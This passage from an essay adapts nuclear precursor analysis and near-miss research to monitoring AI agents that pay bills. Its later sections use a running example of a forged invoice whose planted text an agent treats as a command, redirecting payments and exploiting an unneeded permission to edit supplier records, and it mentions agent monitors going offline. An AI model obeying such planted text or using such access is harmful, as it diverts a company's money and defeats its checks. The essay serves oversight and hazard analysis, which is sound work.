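Subtracting the usual risk leaves an increase of about $8.3 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly three times the increase for diesel A alone. Five days account for about two-thirds of the total increase. Assessing the two faults separately and adding the results would have given only about $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

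Analysts have to avoid counting maintenance twice, because the plant models already allow for it. In one of the NRC's examples, the model has each diesel out for maintenance or testing about 1.5% of the time, which comes to about 32 hours over three months. If the second diesel was out for only 15 hours while the first was broken, the standard allowance covers it. If it was out for seven days during a 15-day fault, the allowance of about five hours is far too small, and the analyst has to model the overlap explicitly. (The NRC's own working gives 2.5 hours, because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same.)

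Sometimes engineers discover only later that two problems overlapped. A reactor might shut down unexpectedly while everything the crew needs works properly. Twenty days later, a backup pump fails a test, and engineers find that it would not have worked on the day of the shutdown either. The shutdown was riskier than it looked, even though nobody needed the pump.

Analysts look for overlaps by searching the plant's other event reports, going back no more than a year. They can miss some because operators do not usually have to report the failure of one of several redundant systems. The analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk analysts.

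### One in a million, and one in 170

An event counts as a precursor if its conditional core damage probability, or the increase in core damage probability, is at least $10^{-6}$ (one in a million). The NRC considers a precursor important at $10^{-4}$ and significant at $10^{-3}$, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The invented storm would be a significant precursor, and the diesel that was broken for 90 days would be an ordinary one, even with the overlap.

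For initiating events, the threshold can be higher than $10^{-6}$. The NRC estimates the risk of the plant losing certain normal means of removing heat, with no way of recovering them. If that figure is above $10^{-6}$, it becomes the plant's threshold. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the results, but a riskier event at one plant may not count when a less risky one elsewhere does. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused an automatic shutdown and a partial loss of outside power. Analysts estimated a probability of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, below Waterford's threshold of $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, so it was not a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas Project that July was a precursor, although its estimated probability was lower, at $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

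The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. The nozzles that carry the control rod mechanisms through the top of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the vessel head had degraded. The NRC's analysis also covered two other problems found on different dates. Debris could have clogged the sump that supplies recirculated water to the emergency cooling system, and the high-pressure pumps might not have worked properly with that water.

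These faults were especially dangerous in combination because the damaged vessel head made a major leak more likely, and the plant would have relied on the sump and the pumps after such a leak. The NRC estimated that the faults together had increased the probability of core damage by $6 \times 10^{-3}$, or about 1 in 170. No American plant had a core damage accident that year, so a count of those accidents would not have distinguished Davis-Besse from the others.

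### Ten precursors in 2024

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. The initial screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Eight of those reports produced nine precursors because a faulty diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted as one precursor for each of the plant's two reactors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the operator had filed no event report.

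Two of the ten were initiating events, and the other eight were degraded conditions that had each lasted at least three months. Six involved diesel generators or their supporting equipment. At Catawba 2, for instance, a failed controller affected the ventilation of a diesel generator room for 274 days.

The ten precursors were among 74 between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

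The NRC publishes a precursor index, which adds up the risk from all the precursors in a year and averages it across plants. The index reflects differences in severity that a count of precursors would miss, but it depends heavily on a few estimates. If analysts had overstated the risk from the two largest precursors by a factor of two, correcting the error would cut the ten-year total by about a third. The accuracy of such estimates therefore matters to anyone who wants to base oversight on an index.

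Neither the number of precursors nor the index showed a statistically significant trend over the decade. The breakdown by type of equipment is more informative because it helps inspectors decide what to check. The NRC identified 16 precursors involving diesel generator failures in the three years to 2024, which equals the highest three-year total on record, although these precursors also showed no statistically significant trend over the full ten years.

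Recent years are harder to compare with the programme's early ones. The NRC reports a large fall in precursors since 1969, but it also thinks the counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because the old screening often left out failures of single safety systems. Sattison argued in 2004 that the methods had changed too much for anyone to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports. According to Lochbaum, the NRC also stopped requiring operators to report many minor events, and they filed only 370 event reports in the 2013 fiscal year, compared with 3,861 in 1981. A company that keeps adjusting what its monitors flag would have the same trouble telling whether its agent had become safer.

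### How a risk estimate changes oversight

The NRC decides when to tighten oversight using a separate system, the Reactor Oversight Process, rather than a formula based on the precursor index. The process uses many of the same risk models.

When inspectors find that a plant's operator has done something wrong, the NRC gives the finding a colour. For findings that affect the risk of core damage, the colours match the precursor programme's scale. A Green finding increased the probability of core damage by less than $10^{-6}$, a White one by $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, a Yellow one by $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ and a Red one by at least $10^{-4}$. The NRC also gives colours to performance indicators, which operators report every quarter, and to findings in areas such as security and emergency planning, where core damage is not the right measure.

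The colours then determine which column of an "action matrix" the plant goes into. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out five:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Carries out its normal inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | Adds an inspection of how the operator has dealt with the causes |
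| 3 | One Yellow result | Adds a broader inspection and checks how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Inspects in depth, examines the plant's safety culture and obtains written commitments; may order a shutdown |
| 5 | Overall performance that the NRC judges unacceptable | Orders the plant to shut down |

Most of this is predictable from the colours, but the last column depends on judgement. A plant belongs there when the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public. Officials can also depart from the matrix, but the agency's executive director must approve each departure and inform the commissioners.

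Before a plant can leave Column 4, the NRC checks that the operator has met its written commitments; a quiet quarter is not enough. The NRC can also keep some of the extra oversight in place for up to two years afterwards. Few plants reach Column 4. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reported that five of the country's 95 reactors were in the second category for 2025.

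A precursor does not necessarily lead to an NRC inspection finding, because findings concern mistakes by the operator. The NRC generally assesses each mistake separately, while its precursor analysts include everything that was wrong at the time, whoever was to blame. If a storm cuts off outside power while a diesel generator is out for properly planned maintenance, the event may be a serious precursor even though the operator may have done nothing wrong.

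A company overseeing an AI agent would have to choose which approach to use. If a forged invoice gets past a correctly set up payee check, perhaps nobody deserves a reprimand, but the company might still want to limit the agent until it has a better check.

### Whether small findings should add up

Until 2026, three or more White results in one area of performance would move a plant to Column 3, as would one Yellow. NRC staff proposed ending the rule on White results in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). They argued that White results are of only low to moderate significance, and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. The commissioners approved the change in January 2026 (*Staff Requirements*, 2026).

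The staff's evidence is not very strong. A rule designed to catch plants with many small problems should rarely trigger in a decade when few plants have them, so we can't infer from ten quiet years whether it would have been useful in a worse decade. The staff were also working under a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency's wider changes, including some still proposed, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%.

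The old rule did have a weakness, though. Three White findings at the bottom of the White range add up to an increase of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still White, while three near the top add up to almost $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is well into Yellow. The old rule treated both groups like a Yellow finding. The new rule treats neither group that way, so it doesn't distinguish between them either. Adding up the probabilities would, at least where the NRC has calculated a number and not just a colour. A precursor rule for agents would add up probabilities in this way, but the NRC has never used such a sum to decide which column a plant belongs in.

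The commissioners also approved the exemption for White findings that operators identify themselves. These findings no longer move a plant out of Column 1, though the NRC still inspects how the operator fixed the problem. This gives operators more reason to look for faults and admit to them. The staff thought about 20% of past White findings might have qualified.

### Mainly a way to learn

The precursor programme mostly helps the NRC and the industry learn and track trends. Its analysts use real events to check and improve the risk models, and they send their results to plant operators. The commissioners decided in 1998 that this work should stay independent of licensing. The programme does affect how the NRC judges itself. In 2008, the agency's targets included having no significant precursors in any year.

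Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the programme "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin." He argued that by the time the analysts finished, the plant and the industry had already identified the necessary repairs and had made or planned them. He knew of no case in which a precursor analysis had revealed a new problem or changed how quickly anyone fixed a known one.

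This is one critic's view from 2015, and the NRC says its analyses have since become much faster. Lochbaum also considered mainly what the programme does for the plant where an event happened, whereas a pattern such as the recent run of diesel failures appears only when somebody compares many plants. But his point about speed still partly holds, because in 2024 analysts took about three and a half months to screen out the Waterford transformer fire, even without a full analysis.

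When the NRC needs an answer sooner, it uses a different process in which staff make a rougher estimate of the risk within several days of an event. The agency uses this estimate to help decide how large an inspection to launch. A company whose agent makes hundreds of payments a day would probably need a similarly quick estimate to decide whether to restrict the agent, and could do the careful analysis later.

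## How well have near misses predicted accidents?

Scoring an AI agent's near misses is useful only if near misses are related to later accidents. Safety researchers have made two claims about this. One is that near misses reveal the causes of accidents, so finding out why a train passed a red signal without hitting anything helps explain why trains collide. The other is that near misses predict accident rates, so a rise in near misses means more accidents are likely.

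Near misses can share causes with accidents without predicting how many accidents happen, and they can predict the number without sharing the causes. When a driver misses a red signal, the outcome depends largely on the track layout. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, points out that a driver might miss two signals for the same reasons, even though a collision is possible at only one of them. If most missed signals were in places where no collision was possible, they would reveal causes well but be a poor guide to the number of collisions. Conversely, a large factory may have more near misses and more deaths than a small one just because more people work there, even if the near misses and deaths have different causes.

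A rule that tightens oversight when the near-miss total gets too high relies mainly on the claim about rates. The claim about causes matters more for deciding what to fix.

### Heinrich's triangle

Both claims go back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He used insurance claims to estimate that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

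Other researchers found different ratios. According to Wright, Bird's 1976 study of about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies found that for every serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 incidents with property damage and 600 with no visible damage. West German records suggested about 70,000 near accidents for every death.

Heinrich also sorted about 50,000 accidents by cause and reported that the causes of major injuries, minor injuries and harmless accidents were nearly identical. But each accident got only one cause, such as "inattention" or "poor discipline", and Heinrich seems to have assigned them all without anyone checking. Nobody can repeat the work. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports safety writer Fred Manuele's complaint that the original files no longer exist and that Heinrich revised the ratio in later editions without explanation. The 1980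 edition, which has two co-authors, rejects the idea that minor and severe injuries have the same causes.

There is no good reason to expect a fixed ratio of minor to severe outcomes. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) compared the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes among emergency department patients and medication errors, and found that they varied widely. From 1993 to 2003, serious accidents steadily became a smaller share of British road accidents, and minor ones a larger share.

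A safety measure can also reduce one kind of event without affecting another. If the payments company stops its agent from mistyping digits, it may have far fewer near misses but just as many forged invoices.

### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Wright tested this on 240 incidents at one British railway company, which ranged from near misses to property damage to injuries and deaths. Wright assigned the incidents 750 codes from a list of 21 possible causes and compared how often each cause appeared at each level of severity. Only three causes differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors due to a lack of knowledge.

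Wright called this "qualified support" for shared causes, which seems fair. With only 240 incidents split into three groups, a cause would have to differ quite a lot between groups to reach statistical significance, so the other 18 causes may differ more than they appear to. A later Dutch study, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), also found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses where trains had passed signals at danger.

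Evidence from other industries is more mixed. Wright describes a 1998 study by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer of 371 reported errors in blood transfusion. The causes of near misses and actual events did not differ significantly among errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so, but they did differ among errors that would have had no ill effects. This suggests that a company can learn about accidents from near misses that could have ended badly, but perhaps not from trivial ones. However, the researchers set a very strict standard for calling a difference significant, which made them less likely to find one.

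In a 1992 Finnish study, Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents at work with 79 other serious ones and concluded that their causes differed. Work habits made up 17% of the factors in the non-fatal accidents and 11% in the fatal ones, while organisational factors made up 7% in the non-fatal accidents and 11% in the fatal ones. Wright objects that most of the 14 factors had similar shares in both groups, and that the researchers did not test each factor individually.

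In one of the larger studies, Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 6,435 minor injuries with 408 major ones at Shell's site in Deer Park, Texas. Workers had been doing similar work before both kinds of injury. They were assembling or dismantling equipment in 28% of the minor cases and 29% of the major ones, and handling materials in 21% of the minor cases and 26% of the major ones. The researchers took this as evidence that minor and major injuries have identical causes, but as Wright says, an activity is not a cause. Two people can be injured while moving a drum for different reasons.

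### Do their numbers rise and fall together?

Counting staff injuries may not tell a chemical company how likely its plant is to explode. Wright cites a 1993 study by Tinline and Wright that found little or no correlation between injuries that kept people off work and accidental releases of chemicals. At a Dutch plant, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all such injuries happened away from the chemical process, for example on the stairs. Hale proposed drawing a separate triangle for each type of accident, so that a small leak counts as a warning of a large one but a fall on the stairs does not.

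Oil industry figures, also cited by Wright, show a somewhat closer relationship. Deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with injuries that caused lost working time and 0.47 with injuries that only restricted someone's duties. Injuries that caused lost time therefore accounted for about 43% of the variation in deaths, and those that restricted duties for about 22% (the squares of the correlations). Companies varied in how they defined both kinds of injury, which may have weakened the correlations.

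The best test of whether minor events predict deaths comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine with more injuries and reportable no-injury events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Mines that had a death averaged 1.76 no-injury events the year before, compared with 0.12 at other mines.

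Much of that gap arises because some mines are bigger. Per 200,000 hours worked, the averages were 1.21 and 0.18, so the ratio falls from about 15 to about 7. Yorio and Moore therefore also ran a model that controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of event:

| One more of these in a year | Change in odds of a death next year, no controls | Change with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
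| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

With controls, the no-injury events still predicted deaths, but the two kinds of less severe injury did not. This result counts against Heinrich's triangle but gives some support to using near misses as predictors. Yorio and Moore suggest that the no-injury events may have had more in common with fatal accidents than the less severe injuries did. About 75% were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. US law also requires mines to report these events, so they are much more serious than the average workplace near miss.

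Yorio and Moore calculated that about 83 no-injury events would raise the risk of a death as much as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so it would take only about 25 in the model without controls, since $1.08^{25}$ is roughly 6.8, and about 16 with controls. The study therefore doesn't give a fixed ratio between near misses and injuries. Yorio and Moore also expect that reducing minor events would reduce deaths by some unknown amount. This is plausible, but the study observed mines without testing any intervention.

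### Adding precursors up

Nuclear analysts avoid the need for a fixed ratio by giving each event its own probability of ending in an accident. To turn these into an accident rate, they add them up and divide by exposure, which for reactors is the number of years of operation:

$$\text{accident rate} \approx \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{\text{reactor-years}}$$

Analysts can use precursors to estimate an accident rate even if no accident has happened. Suppose 100 reactors run for five years, or 500 reactor-years. Analysts find one precursor with a 0.003 probability of leading to an accident, ten with a probability of 0.0001 and fifty with a probability of 0.00001. These probabilities add up to 0.0045. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 0.000009 per reactor-year, or one accident in about 110,000 reactor-years.

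*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains that a probabilistic risk assessment relies on estimates of how often each accident sequence should begin, and that the precursor sum replaces those estimates with events that actually occurred.

Unfortunately, a simple sum can count the same risk more than once. The invented storm from the previous section, with its two diesel generators, shows how. The chance of core damage was 0.00009 per storm, so 10,000 storms should cause 0.9 accidents on average. Now suppose an analyst scores every one of them by the NRC's method:

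| What happened in the storm | Expected number of storms | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A worked | 9,700 | 0.00009 | 0.87 |
| A failed, B worked | 291 | 0.003 | 0.87 |
| Both failed, crew restored power | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Core damage | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| All storms | 10,000 | | 3.46 |

The sum is nearly four times too high because the scores in the top row already include the chance that diesel A fails and everything else then goes wrong, and the analyst counts that risk again when diesel A does fail.

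To avoid this, the analyst can choose one stage of the sequence and give every event that reaches it the same score. For example, diesel A fails in 300 of the 10,000 storms, including those in which more goes wrong later. Scoring each of those 300 storms at 0.003 gives the correct total of 0.9, as does scoring all 10,000 storms at 0.00009 each.

Wheatley and colleagues raise the same objection about Three Mile Island, which the NRC scored as 1 because the core was damaged. A valve that stuck open could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have damaged the core. They want a stricter definition of a precursor that fixes the point from which analysts calculate the probability.

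Double counting should inflate this year's and last year's totals by a similar amount, so it matters less if we only want to know which year was riskier. It matters a lot if a company reads the total as an actual accident rate or compares it with the rate it has decided to tolerate.

### Learning about each barrier separately

Another approach is to estimate each barrier's reliability and multiply the results. *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (Bier, 1993) addresses how to estimate the frequency of rare events from their precursors. Bayesian methods are one way to do this. The analyst starts with a prior estimate for each barrier and revises it whenever something tests that barrier.

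Suppose the analyst's prior belief about diesel A is worth 100 past starts with three failures. The diesel then fails five times in 50 real starts. The revised estimate of its failure probability is

$$\frac{3 + 5}{100 + 50} \approx 5.3\%$$

The analyst does the same for diesel B and the crew, then multiplies the three probabilities by how often storms cut off the power. The analyst counts successes as well as failures, and counts each test of a barrier once. The result has an uncertainty range, which is wide when there is little data.

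Barriers tend to fail together, which makes it harder to predict accidents from near misses. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) notes that a safety system's chance of failing in an accident generally differs from its chance of failing in normal conditions. An analyst therefore needs a prior belief about each barrier and another about how their failures are related. With few events to learn from, this second belief can largely determine the answer. The choice of formula may matter too. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several formulas that other researchers had proposed.

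### The first nuclear estimates and what followed

The NRC's first precursor report estimated the rate of severe core damage from 1969 to 1979 at $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ per reactor-year, according to Sattison. That is about one accident in 430 reactor-years, an alarming rate for an industry with dozens of reactors.

The industry soon challenged the report. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (2017) lists a 1982 review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island. Reviews by the University of Maryland and a consulting firm followed in 1983. By 1985, Oak Ridge National Laboratory had reviewed all the comments, and the NRC had published a report by D. Rubenstein called *Core Damage Overestimation*.

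The estimate was fairly close for its own period. Figures from Wheatley and colleagues imply that American reactors had run for no more than about 860 reactor-years by 1980. At the estimated rate, they should have had at most two core damage accidents, and they had one. But this is weak support, because that accident was Three Mile Island, which seems to have been included in the estimate. One accident in 860 reactor-years is a rate of $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ per reactor-year, so Three Mile Island alone would account for at least half of the estimate.

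The next report covered 1980 and 1981 and gave a rate of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, about 14 times lower. Precursors had not become rarer, since analysts found 58 in those two years compared with 169 in the previous eleven, so counting them would not have shown the improvement. They had become much less serious, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra safeguards and fewer linked failures.

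Since 1980, American plants have had no core damage accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count 3,440 reactor-years from then until roughly the time of their 2018 paper, so we can ask how surprising that is under each estimate:

| Source of the estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors from 1969–1979 | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 7.9 | 0.04% |
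| Precursors from 1980–1981 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.55 | 58% |
| Wheatley and colleagues, from 1980 on | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.2 | 81% |

The first estimate is clearly too high for the later plants. Either it was too high from the start, or the changes after Three Mile Island made reactors much safer, or both. The record fits the two lower estimates about equally well and would also fit one ten times lower still, so we can't use it to determine which is closest.

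Nor can anyone check individual scores properly. We normally test a forecaster by checking whether about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance happened, but very few events score that high. Jang, Park and Jae (2017), in *Development of an Accident Sequence Precursor Methodology*, report that of 63,005 events at American plants from 1969 to 2005, only five had a conditional probability of core damage of 1% or more, and only three had 10% or more.

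The method did worst in Japan. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a combined rate for Japan, South Korea and India, using rough probabilities based on an international severity scale. The estimate was $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ without the events of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck two nuclear plants at Fukushima, and those events added $12.1 \times 10^{-4}$. Ordinary equipment failures had given little indication of how likely a tsunami was to disable several reactors at once.

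Such gaps also occur outside rare disasters. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its risk models did not cover about 30% of the more significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts had not anticipated those events, but could still study them afterwards.

### How close the cars came

Road safety researchers have a big advantage over nuclear analysts because cars crash often enough to check the predictions. They also have a natural measure of how close a near miss was. Time to collision is the number of seconds two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

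Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate how often vehicles will collide from how close they usually come. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the size of floods bigger than any on record. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, set out the main version:

1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter between two vehicles.
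2. Put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher numbers are more dangerous and zero is a crash.
3. Choose a threshold *u*, such as −1.1 seconds, and keep only the encounters that came closer than that.
4. Fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to those encounters. It has a scale σ, which reflects how widely they are spread, and a shape ξ, which reflects how quickly the most extreme ones become rare.
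5. Extend the curve to zero and read off the crash risk *R*.
6. Scale this up from the period observed to a whole year.

The formula for the fifth step is

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

If *u* is −1.1, σ is 0.30 and ξ is −0.2, then *R* is about 0.0013, or 1 in 740. If σ is 0.25 instead, *R* falls to 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000. So a small error in estimating σ when fitting the curve can change *R* more than fiftyfold.

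Researchers can fit the curve without crash records and without assuming a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. But *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the method assumes the pattern is smooth enough to extend to events nobody has observed. If drivers brake much harder in the last half-second, for instance, the curve may predict too many crashes.

Liu and colleagues tested the method at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They used simulated traffic, because they wanted to know whether planners could predict crashes at a junction before building it. A machine learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled the cars. The researchers ran five one-hour simulations of each junction and compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023. These are the crashes per year at four of the junctions:

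| Junction | Predicted, each run fitted separately | Predicted, all runs pooled | Recorded | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.79 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 |
| D | 4.25 | 2.11 | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 |

When the researchers fitted a curve to each run and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the plausible range for the true rate. The method also correctly identified junction D as the most dangerous.

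This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The ranges are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five. Pooling the same simulated conflicts before fitting the curve cut the prediction for junction B from 1.79 to 0.01, and only three of the five pooled predictions fell within range.

The scaling is questionable too. The researchers matched their traffic to the weekday morning peak but scaled the results to every hour of the year, including nights. Their published formula also leaves out the number of close encounters, which we normally need to turn a risk per encounter into a yearly rate.

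The comparison with other methods is more convincing. The machine learning model sometimes produced crashes, and when the researchers counted these directly, they predicted zero crashes a year at some junctions and 47,304 at junction D. The model had learned from many close encounters but very few crashes, so its near misses were far more realistic than its crashes. A standard traffic simulator, in which cars follow fixed rules, produced no usable predictions.

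Conflict counts can predict crashes poorly when observers don't measure how close each conflict came to a crash. Wright describes a 1991 study by Brown, in which observers recorded 665 conflicts over three days at a site with 378 crashes in the previous five years. Left turns accounted for 142 of the crashes, but the observers saw very few left-turn conflicts. Anyone who used the conflict counts to decide which traffic movement to make safer would probably have chosen the wrong one.

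Automated vehicles make this kind of data much easier to collect because their sensors constantly track their surroundings. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that the study applied extreme value models to six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate the crash risk at any given moment. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis and Zhou, 2025) extended the work to whole road corridors and included near misses between vehicles and roadside structures. More data should make the curves more stable, but an estimate of momentary risk is harder to check than a yearly total, because almost every moment passes without a crash.

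### When prediction works

Near misses have predicted accidents best when both could come from the same sequence of events. A rock fall that misses a miner differs from one that kills a miner mainly in where the miner was standing. Injuries on the stairs of a chemical plant, however many, do not lead to explosions. An analyst should therefore count an event only if they can say which accident it could have become, and how.

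It also helps to measure how close the event came to causing harm. For drivers, this can be an objective figure, such as a time to collision of 0.8 seconds. Asking people for their opinion works less well. When British railway staff rated the incidents they reported to a confidential scheme, they said that a third could have killed someone. Wright suggests that some may have exaggerated to get attention, while others may have imagined every possible failure happening at once. The scheme's administrators then tried rating the incidents themselves, but their ratings were also unreliable. Where there is no physical distance to measure, as with a forged invoice, the nearest equivalent is probably the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed, as in the nuclear method.

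Predicting an accident rate from near misses also requires knowing the exposure, meaning how much activity could have led to an accident. The mines with the most near misses were often just the ones where people worked the most hours, and the Leeds predictions depend on how busy the junctions are outside the morning peak. A company should be able to measure an AI agent's exposure relatively easily by counting its payments or tasks. But it would have to count the risky ones separately, because 1,000 payments to familiar suppliers are less risky than 1,000 payments to new ones.

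The hardest condition to meet may be that the system stays the same between the near misses and the accidents they are supposed to predict. Wright describes a study of Finnish construction in which the rate of fatal accidents rose after building activity declined, so a relationship measured during a boom might have misled people in a slump. The American reactors changed so much after Three Mile Island that the first estimate was soon out of date. Those changes took years of engineering work, whereas a company can change an agent's model, tools or permissions in an afternoon.

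## What would count as a precursor for an AI agent?

Before a company can score its agent's near misses, it has to decide which events to score. An agent that pays bills will often have requests rejected, repeat attempts and skip steps, and most of these events could never have cost anyone money.

The narrow definition of a precursor gives an analyst four questions to ask about each event:

1. Which accident could this have become? The answer should be specific, such as "the company pays more than €10,000 to the wrong account and cannot get it back".
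2. What steps lead from the event to that accident?
3. Which barrier did the event call on, or which barrier was missing?
4. Given what had already gone wrong, was the probability of the accident above the threshold?

An event counts as a precursor only if the analyst can answer the first three questions and the answer to the fourth is yes. Other events may still involve problems worth fixing.

In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the nuclear safety consultant Corcoran (2004) offers a way to make the word "slightly" in the definition of a near miss more precise. He asks what kept an event from ending badly and whether that safeguard was robust. In the mid-1990s, a steam pipe broke at the Millstone 2 reactor and injured nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. That was a near miss because a lunch break is not a reliable safeguard. For the payments agent, a payee check that catches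 98% of wrong account numbers is fairly robust, but relying on an approver who happens to remember where a supplier banks is closer to relying on luck, as at Millstone.

One weakness of these questions is that they only identify precursors on paths somebody has already thought of. Relief valves had stuck open at reactors before Three Mile Island, and in hindsight Corcoran counts every case as a precursor. But few engineers at the time would have believed that operators could miss the symptoms of a stuck valve, or reduce the flow of cooling water when the reactor was short of it. An analyst asking the four questions in 1978 might well have dismissed those events. A company therefore also needs a way for staff to report alarming events that fit no known path, as the National Academy of Engineering committee recommended.

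### Finding the paths

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. An analyst can also use these groups to look for paths to an incident before one happens. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive error" describes visible behaviour and does not imply that agents think as people do.

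The forged invoice involves all three factors. The software passes the invoice to the model without separating the supplier's text from the company's instructions, which is a system factor. The planted text is a contextual factor, and so is the agent's permission to edit supplier records, which it doesn't need to pay bills. The agent then makes a cognitive error by treating the text as a command. Each factor suggests a different repair, and removing the editing permission is much easier than retraining the model.

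A list of factors can remind an analyst what to consider, but it doesn't show whether the analyst has missed something. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends a more methodical approach, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which aviation and other industries already use. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps which people and programs control what. For every command in the system, the analyst asks how it could become unsafe, then what could cause that.

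A command can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for the approver's power to reject a payment:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The approver lets a forged invoice through |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The approver rejects a genuine invoice, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The approver rejects the payment after the bank has already sent it |
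| It lasts too long or not long enough | The approver puts the payment on hold, but the hold expires over the weekend |

An analyst who assumed the approver could only notice or miss a forgery would overlook the last two rows. Mylius cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA doesn't give probabilities, so the analyst still needs something like an event tree to tell the likely paths from the unlikely ones.

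### Sorting the candidates

As in a reactor, some candidate events start a possible accident, while others are faults that leave the company less protected if one starts:

| Candidate | Type | Possible accident | Barrier called on or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay the wrong account | Initiating event | Lost payment | Payee check, approver and recall |
| The agent tries to open payroll files without permission | Initiating event | Leak of employees' bank details | Access controls |
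| The program that monitors the agent stops running | Degraded condition | Any loss the monitor would have caught in time | Monitor |
| The agent can edit supplier records | Degraded condition | Lost payment | Payee check, which a forger can now defeat |

Degraded conditions are easy to overlook because nothing happens. Australia's offshore energy regulator still requires operators to notify it when a control measure they have identified as critical to safety is damaged, lost or removed (NOPSEMA, 2026). An equivalent rule for agents would require a report whenever someone switched off a monitor, even if the agent behaved perfectly while it was off.

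The analyst also needs to know when the fault began. The NRC counts all the time a component could not function, including the time before anyone noticed. If a monitor fails on 1 March and an engineer discovers this on 1 June, the company was exposed for three months, even if the repair takes ten minutes.

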